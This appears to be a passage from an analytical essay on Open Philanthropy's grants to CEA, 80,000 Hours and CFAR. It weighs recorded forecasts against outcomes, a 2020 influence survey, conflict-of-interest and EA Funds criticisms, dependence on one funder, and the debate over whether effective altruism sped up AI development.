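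Open Philanthropy had several doubts about CEA. Staff who attended its EA Global conferences in 2015 and 2016 thought they could have been better organised and at times put too much emphasis on prestige and popularity. CEA had also made mistakes in public relations and used "overly aggressive marketing", and Open Philanthropy was unsure about the value of CEA's research.

Open Philanthropy planned to renew the grant for between $1.25 million and $2.5 million, while keeping its share below half of CEA's budget. The 2018 renewal, £2 million, was slightly above that range. Open Philanthropy now described the grant's purpose as supporting a community focused on reducing global catastrophic risks. It had discussed results with CEA but reported them only internally, so outsiders cannot see how it answered most of its follow-up questions.

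### Forecasts and outcomes

Open Philanthropy recorded forecasts for both 2017 grants. Those about Giving What We Can's membership were Beckstead's own.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can has 3,500 to 5,000 members on 1 January 2018 | 71% | Almost certainly not: about 3,278 in mid-December |
| It has fewer than 3,500 | 7% | Almost certainly |
| 80,000 Hours claims at least 1,500 IASPCs in 2017 | 66% | No: 1,205 on the original definition |
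| It claims at least 2,400 | 33% | No on the original definition; about 2,400 on a new one |
| It hires at least two people in 2017 | 60% | Yes: three |
| It raises at least $750,000 from other donors by February 2017 | 70% | Yes: about $1 million |
| It raises at least $1.25 million from them by then | 35% | No |

The membership figure comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA’s 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017), which reports 2,430 members at the start of the year and 848 new ones by 18 December. To reach 3,500, another 222 people, about a quarter of the number who had already joined that year, would have had to join in the last two weeks. CEA said growth had slowed because it now presented the pledge as a serious lifetime commitment instead of emphasising recruitment.

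80,000 Hours changed its unit during the year. It decided that some changes rated 10 were worth 100 or 1,000, which doubled its 2017 total to roughly 2,400. About 1,000 of these came from one person, whose career change it had first recorded in 2016. The original definition is the fairer test, because otherwise an organisation could meet a forecast by redefining what it counts. 80,000 Hours also dropped its target of tripling its IASPCs, which it admitted it would have missed, and replaced it with a target of 40 changes rated 10. It recorded 50.

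Both growth forecasts were too optimistic because both organisations spent 2017 moving away from recruiting large numbers of people and towards helping a smaller number of committed ones. Beckstead favoured a small community of specialists, so he may well have approved of the change. The missed forecasts are better evidence that he failed to predict the organisations' strategies than that the grants failed.

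### Who caused a career change?

80,000 Hours recorded a career change when someone said the organisation had led them to switch plans and they expected to do more good as a result. The number of such reports matters less than the organisation's counterfactual impact. 80,000 Hours illustrated this with its 100 changes rated 10. If none of these people would ever have changed without it, and each has 30 years of work ahead, it influenced 3,000 years of work, but only 200 if they would all have made the same change two years later.

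Several organisations can also take credit for the same person. Someone might hear about AI risk at a CFAR workshop, attend a CEA conference and then get advice from 80,000 Hours. EA Global supplied 23% of the strongest applicants for 80,000 Hours' coaching, and CEA used referrals to that coaching as its main measure of success for local groups. CFAR had also adopted 80,000 Hours' measure of career changes, so adding the three organisations' totals would count some people more than once.

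80,000 Hours estimated that only 40% of the people whose plan changes it rated 10 in 2017 had started having an impact. Most of the others were applying to graduate school, studying or building skills. The organization knew of more than 15 people aiming to do technical AI safety research at graduate school because of its work, one of whom had already published a paper. This is the most direct evidence from 2017 that the 80,000 Hours grant served Beckstead's aims on AI, although the organization's work before the grant must have influenced many of these people.

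### The 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy tried to get better evidence by asking people what had influenced them. Between September and November 2020, Rose and Zabel surveyed people who mostly worked on longtermist priorities or were interested in doing so. Open Philanthropy and its advisers chose people whose careers they expected to be especially valuable. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, a high response rate for a questionnaire that took about three hours.

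Respondents first described, without being given a list, what had most increased the good they expected to do. They then rated 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups by how much each had helped or hindered them, and named the three that had helped most. The researchers also calculated results that gave more weight to people whose careers the advisers considered more valuable.

Rose reported in *Introduction & Takeaways* that 80,000 Hours and CEA were in the top group on several measures, along with EA groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and the writings of Bostrom, Peter Singer and Eliezer Yudkowsky. CFAR was in a second tier, which matched the top group on some measures but did worse on others. Organisations and writings associated with the rationality community, to which CFAR belongs, tended to receive more negative responses than the rest, though there were exceptions.

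This is good evidence that the organisations influenced people whom Open Philanthropy wanted to reach, but much weaker evidence of how large the influence was. When respondents could name anything, including their parents or their own character, fewer than 16 of the 217 listed CEA among their most important influences, and fewer than 16 listed CFAR.

Rose pointed out that the data were mainly about success stories. The survey could provide little information about people who started on this path and left, or people the community put off entirely. It also had no comparison group of similar people who had never encountered 80,000 Hours, CEA or CFAR, so respondents had to guess how their lives would otherwise have gone.

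The question format also affected the answers. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents saw a list that included it, but only 13th or 15th when they had to name influences themselves. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy was running the survey and that it could see who wrote each answer, and some may have hoped for its money. Some of the advisers who chose the respondents worked at organisations on the list.

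Most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018, a period that includes the years of Beckstead's main grants and some time before them. The rankings did not account for what each organisation cost. A high ranking therefore shows that an organisation mattered to these people, but not how much influence it would have lost without Open Philanthropy's money.

### The organisations in 2025 and 2026

After the exit grant to CFAR, Open Philanthropy continued to support the SPARC summer school through CFAR, and in 2022 it granted $700,000 over two years for this. It also continued to fund CEA, including £240,000 in 2024 for CEA's work with local groups.

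In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025), CEA's chief executive until 2017, wrote that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups at universities. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He said some people who work on AI safety expect effective altruism to fade away, but argued that it should take on neglected problems that AGI will create. If students now hear about AI risk directly, CEA may matter less as a way into the field than it did for the people in the 2020 survey.

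80,000 Hours has grown the most. It spent about $770,000 in 2017 and $10.4 million in 2024, and had 50 staff by early 2026, according to its *Half-year update*. On 1 April 2025 it became independent of Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed it and CEA.

80,000 Hours has also made AI its main focus. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it argued that people have a chance to influence AGI before governments and companies settle on laws and norms. By May 2026, it was concentrating on loss of control and concentration of power, the two dangers Beckstead described in 2017, and on biological threats that AI makes worse (80,000 Hours, 2026).

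80,000 Hours still has a large influence on the EA community. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said the organization had been important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. This survey also reached only people who had stayed involved. Paid marketing, one of the purposes of the 2017 grant, has been less successful. After spending $4.8 million on online advertising and YouTube sponsorship over two and a half years, 80,000 Hours found that the advertisements were not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted, and cut back.

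80,000 Hours now also counts jobs, which are easier to verify than plans. It knew of 142 people who had found jobs or other positions through its job board in 2024. Its headhunting service, which suggests candidates to employers, had carried out 491 searches since 2023, and 80,000 Hours knew of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference.

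## Criticism of the grants and the replies

Beckstead was a trustee of CEA when he investigated the 2017 grant to it. 80,000 Hours was then part of CEA, so the conflict of interest covered both of that year's large grants. Other critics object to how much money depended on the judgement of Beckstead and a few colleagues. The most serious charge is that effective altruists directed money and talented people into AI and so helped create the race they feared.

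### Investigating a charity he helped to govern

A trustee has a duty to act in the charity's interest, while a grant investigator has to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Someone with both duties may judge the charity too kindly without noticing. This criticism applies to both Beckstead and Open Philanthropy, which gave him the job.

The Centre for Effective Altruism disclosed near the top of *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that the grant investigator was also one of its trustees. It published the announcement on the day Open Philanthropy made the grant public. Open Philanthropy publicly named Beckstead as the investigator.

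Open Philanthropy deliberately tolerated such ties. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving" (accepting many failed grants for the sake of a few huge successes), Karnofsky wrote that the organisation did not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. It looked for programme officers with strong connections in their field, so some of them would be friends with the people best suited to receive grants.

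There is a good case for using a grantmaker who already knew the organisations. A stranger might have been more impartial but also easier to impress, because a small charity's reports rarely show whether its staff are able or how honest they are about failure. Beckstead had followed 80,000 Hours for years and would vouch for only about half of the career changes it claimed. Open Philanthropy also published blunt remarks about both organisations' marketing.

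But blunt remarks don't show that the conflict was harmless, because an investigator can criticise a charity freely and still never seriously consider giving it nothing. The main safeguard was that Tuna and Karnofsky made the final decision. Karnofsky was not an ideal check, since he had shared a house with Beckstead and wanted the programme to take little of his time. Beckstead could have told a colleague what he knew and left the recommendation to them. Open Philanthropy may not have done this because it was short of staff, but the extra work seems worthwhile for grants of this size.

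### "Self-recommending"

The best-known criticism from inside the community is mostly about institutions. Hoffman (2017) thought effective altruist organisations gave themselves credit for achievements that nobody had checked, then used the credit to ask for more money and trust. *Effective altruism is self-recommending* begins by comparing them to a three-year-old whose parents gave her stickers for good behaviour. One morning she covered the whole chart with stickers herself, apparently expecting her parents to be proud.

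The argument starts with GiveWell, which became known for careful predictions of how much good a charity would do. GiveWell measured its success by visits to its website and by the money donors gave on its advice. These figures measure how much people trust GiveWell, but not whether the predicted benefits arrived. For example, GiveWell had estimated that VillageReach, a charity that worked on vaccine logistics in Mozambique, could save a life for $1,000, and its recommendation brought the charity over $2 million. GiveWell later doubted its original conclusion, but still counted the $2 million towards its impact.

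Open Philanthropy then used the trust GiveWell had earned to make grants whose results were harder to check. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, mainly to influence the company's approach to safety, and Karnofsky took a seat on the board. Hoffman pointed out that one of OpenAI's leading researchers was Karnofsky's housemate and future brother-in-law, though this was not the central objection.

In February 2017, CEA launched EA Funds, through which it invited ordinary donors to entrust their money to staff of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Beckstead managed two of the four initial funds, one for the long-term future and one for the EA community. CEA explained that it respected these two organisations' evaluations most, and that their staff knew which funding gaps Open Philanthropy would leave unfilled. It said it would still be "a great outcome" if a donation merely added to what Open Philanthropy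 was already funding.

Hoffman called this pattern a confidence game, meaning that each request for trust relied on trust people had already given, with no independent check on results. The essay compares it with Bernie Madoff's investment fraud, but also with the US pension system. Hoffman did not think all such arrangements were bad.

In the essay, Hoffman described Beckstead as smart and as someone who looks for arguments against his own views, and was happy for people to let him choose their donations. He objected to how CEA persuaded them to do so. In his account, CEA attracted people with evidence about global poverty, presented itself as the authority on doing the most good, and then passed their money to one man to spend at his discretion. Hoffman wanted CEA to argue directly for trusting Beckstead.

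CEA replied that it had done so. The fund pages listed Beckstead's writings and the organisations he had supported. For several years he had also advised a large private donor and managed a charitable fund that was an early supporter of the Future of Life Institute, Founders Pledge and two other organisations. CEA called this a strong track record but warned that Open Philanthropy's arrival might make good opportunities harder to find. It also disclosed that he was a CEA trustee and that his earlier fund had given CEA a lot of money.

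Hoffman accepted that CEA had explained the funds clearly. But he argued that newcomers had mostly read about experiments and audits, and would not expect their money to depend on one person's judgement about the far future.

I think CEA's reply answers the charge of concealment better than the charge about evidence. A list of organisations that Beckstead funded early shows where the money went, which is the kind of measure GiveWell's critics objected to. The list would be stronger evidence if CEA had also included his failures and compared his choices with another donor's. Open Philanthropy did better in one respect, because anyone can check its numerical forecasts for the 2017 grants against what happened, although those forecasts cannot show whether the world is safer.

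### The EA Funds dispute

Within a year, members of the EA community were complaining that Beckstead was hardly using his two funds. By April 2018 the Long-Term Future Fund held over $1 million and the EA Community Fund almost $600,000. The Long-Term Future Fund had made one grant, of about $14,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports research on catastrophic risks. The EA Community Fund had also made one, of about $83,000 to EA Sweden. That spring the managers of the other two funds paid out $1.5 million for treating parasitic worms and $750,000 for animal welfare.

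Waiting has a cost. EA organisations had said that they valued a donation a year from now at 12% less than the same donation today. For the two balances together, a year's delay would therefore cost about as much as losing

0.12 × ($1,000,000 + $600,000) = $192,000

The real loss was smaller, because much of the money had arrived only recently, partly from a rush of cryptocurrency donations.

Beckstead said in April that he was a few months behind his unpublished schedule and planned to use the money by July. He expected to make grants about once a year. He would not consider unsolicited proposals from small new projects because he had no time to examine them properly, and a badly chosen project might misrepresent important ideas or survive long enough to keep a better one from starting. He later added that Open Philanthropy could pay for most of the grants he wanted to make. He gave his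 work there priority because it had far more money.

In July 2018 Beckstead recommended grants that would use up both funds. More than $1 million went to five organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, CFAR, 80,000 Hours, CEA and Founders Pledge.

Some people in the community were angry. The website had said that Beckstead had a record of funding newer organisations and that this was "likely to continue". He published one paragraph and four bullet points explaining the payouts. He suggested that the organisations might use the money for higher salaries, better electronics or childcare, so that staff could get more done. An anonymous community member wondered whether this was "a joke or a calculated insult" and concluded that the area had no room for more money.

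The complaint about childcare is weak, since a charity that depends on a few able people may gain a lot by saving their time. The complaint about the choice of recipients is stronger. Donors could have found these five well-known organisations themselves and given them money months earlier. If the best grants were ones Open Philanthropy would make anyway, there was little reason to have funds run by an Open Philanthropy officer. Beckstead also directed public donations to CEA while he was its trustee and it was running the funds.

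Beckstead replied that "likely" had been a mistake and that the page should have said he "may" fund new organisations. At the launch he had not known how the money would be split between old and new organisations, and he then found fewer new ones he wanted to support than he had expected. He also agreed that a manager with more time would be better, if CEA could find someone suitable. The community member who had led the complaints, and who had not given to either fund, accepted that Beckstead had acted in good faith and blamed CEA for not correcting its public statements. One donor, a former CEA employee, was grateful to rely on Beckstead's judgement.

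Committees later took over both funds. This eased the shortage of time and meant that a grant no longer depended on one person's opinion. Open Philanthropy's own committee did the same for many of its EA grants from 2019.

### One large funder

A committee spreads judgement among more people, but the money can still come from one source. In its 2017 announcement, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said it expected some of its biggest supporters to give less once it had Open Philanthropy's $2.5 million, so that it would end up with only $1.5 million more. The other $1 million would replace donations that those supporters could now make elsewhere, but CEA would depend on fewer donors.

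CEA planned to pass on about half of Open Philanthropy's money, either to local groups or through EA Grants, its programme for individuals with promising projects. Beckstead sent people with small proposals to EA Grants. Someone other than Beckstead then judged their proposals, which was a real advantage, but the money still came partly from Open Philanthropy.

Dependence also gives a funder's opinions extra force, even without threats, because a charity needs its largest donor to think well of it. After Open Philanthropy and members of the community complained that the marketing for the EA Global conferences was pushy, CEA cut it back. Applications to the Boston and San Francisco events fell sharply, and CEA decided it had overcorrected.

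More recent critics apply this argument to the whole movement. *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that AI safety money mostly supports a small, privileged community through conferences, fellowships and research groups whose members choose one another. It reports that Coefficient Giving made roughly $840 million in grants in 2025, with nearly $490 million going to long-term and existential risk and about $150 million to global health and development.

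CEA's current head, Zachary Robinson, disputes the general picture in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), saying that global health has for many years received much more of the money than AI. Both claims could be correct, because Jacobin counted one funder's grants in one year and Robinson was describing the whole movement. For someone who runs an AI safety organisation, though, Coefficient Giving's share matters more.

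New donors could reduce this dependence, but many of them will have made their money from AI. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated misbehaving OpenAI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies going public. Some people in the EA community fear that donors who got rich from Anthropic will fund technical research but avoid groups that campaign against AI companies. Having several donors gives much less protection if they all own shares in the same company.

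### Did the pipeline speed up AI?

The philosopher Émile Torres makes the broadest criticism. In 2023, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the term TESCREAL for a group of overlapping beliefs about the future, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these beliefs are driving the race to build artificial general intelligence, Religion News Service (2026) reported. In their view, people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up hold related beliefs. In *TESCREAL*, Torres says the movement has had great influence in Silicon Valley since about 2015.

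In December 2025 Torres published an article calling effective altruism a dangerous cult. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) describes Anthropic as "basically an EA organization" because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the first effective altruists. Torres expects Anthropic's sale of shares to bring the movement billions of dollars, and considers this dangerous. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should take the lead.

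For the movement to have made AI arrive sooner, it must have changed what companies could do as well as what people believed, most plausibly by supplying workers. Samin says in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of people at Anthropic work on making AI more capable because they think the world is better off with Anthropic among the leaders, and that they would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If that is true, concern about safety has given Anthropic workers its rivals could not have hired.

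Safety research can also make AI more useful. Jacobin gives the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which began partly as alignment research and improved the models' performance. Michael Nielsen, the author of a popular online textbook on neural networks, describes a loop in which training more alignment researchers speeds up AI adoption, which then leads to more researchers being trained. In November 2026 he took his textbook offline so that it would not help people join the work.

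That month the philosopher Eric Schliesser, who blogs as nescio13, discussed a newspaper interview with MacAskill in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* (2026). The interview treated Anthropic's share sale as a success for effective altruism, and MacAskill looked forward to a great deal of new charitable money. Schliesser noted that the interviewer never asked how far effective altruism was also responsible for the danger of human extinction. He compared the new money to winning a hand of cards on the Titanic. Schliesser says he objects only to longtermism, not to effective altruism itself, which makes his question harder to dismiss as hostility to the movement.

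Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* argues that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them, even though an effective altruist can easily worry about AI without being a transhumanist. This is a fair criticism of the label, but it doesn't answer Samin's argument, which requires only that some people took jobs they would otherwise have refused.

Another defender, the geneticist Nadav Brandes, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take AI safety very seriously today. The US government's complaint is almost the opposite of Torres's. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses organisations linked to effective altruism of campaigning for tougher AI regulation. The movement may well have both helped one company compete and funded people who want to restrain the whole industry.

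Karnofsky has replied that AI progress would slow only slightly if the people who care about safety left the industry, because the companies have a lot of money and many applicants and could replace most of those who left. A safety researcher who stays may still make a large difference to safety, because fewer people would do that job in their place.

This is the best reply to the charge, but it has two gaps. First, it concerns people leaving now, when the industry is huge. Torres and Schliesser also ask about the past, when the field was small and a few dozen able people may have mattered much more, especially if they started a company. Second, a slight effect can still be important. Beckstead's own case for this work depends on the idea that tiny changes in extinction risk matter a great deal. By that reasoning, a slight speed-up that leaves less time for safety work is a serious harm,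 and defenders have to show that the benefits are larger.

Karnofsky also has a personal interest in the answer. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2023, it disclosed the marriage and said that Open Philanthropy was the biggest supporter of 80,000 Hours. His interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

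All of this concerns effective altruism as a whole, and the link to Beckstead's grants is much weaker. DeepMind and OpenAI existed before his programme began in 2016. If Dario Amodei was among the first effective altruists, as Torres says, the grants cannot have brought him into the movement. The OpenAI grant came from Open Philanthropy's budget for AI risk. Hoffman warned at the time that it might make OpenAI look more trustworthy on safety than it was.

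The grants were also too small to have had a large direct financial effect. By mid-2024 Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, according to Salon (2024). That is about 450 times the $8.9 million that CFAR, 80,000 Hours and CEA received in the six grants Beckstead investigated.

If the grants sped up AI, they probably did so by bringing people into the field, most likely through 80,000 Hours. Beckstead recommended Google Brain's residency as a way into AI safety, but people who learn machine learning for that purpose can later use it to build more powerful systems. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum have accused 80,000 Hours of steering talented young people towards OpenAI and Anthropic, where their presence makes the companies look more responsible.

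Testing this would require knowing how many people took jobs making AI more capable because of these three organisations, how much of that influence the grants paid for, and who would have done the work otherwise. Nobody seems to have published such a count. The career plans that people reported to 80,000 Hours in 2017 do not show where they were working in 2026.
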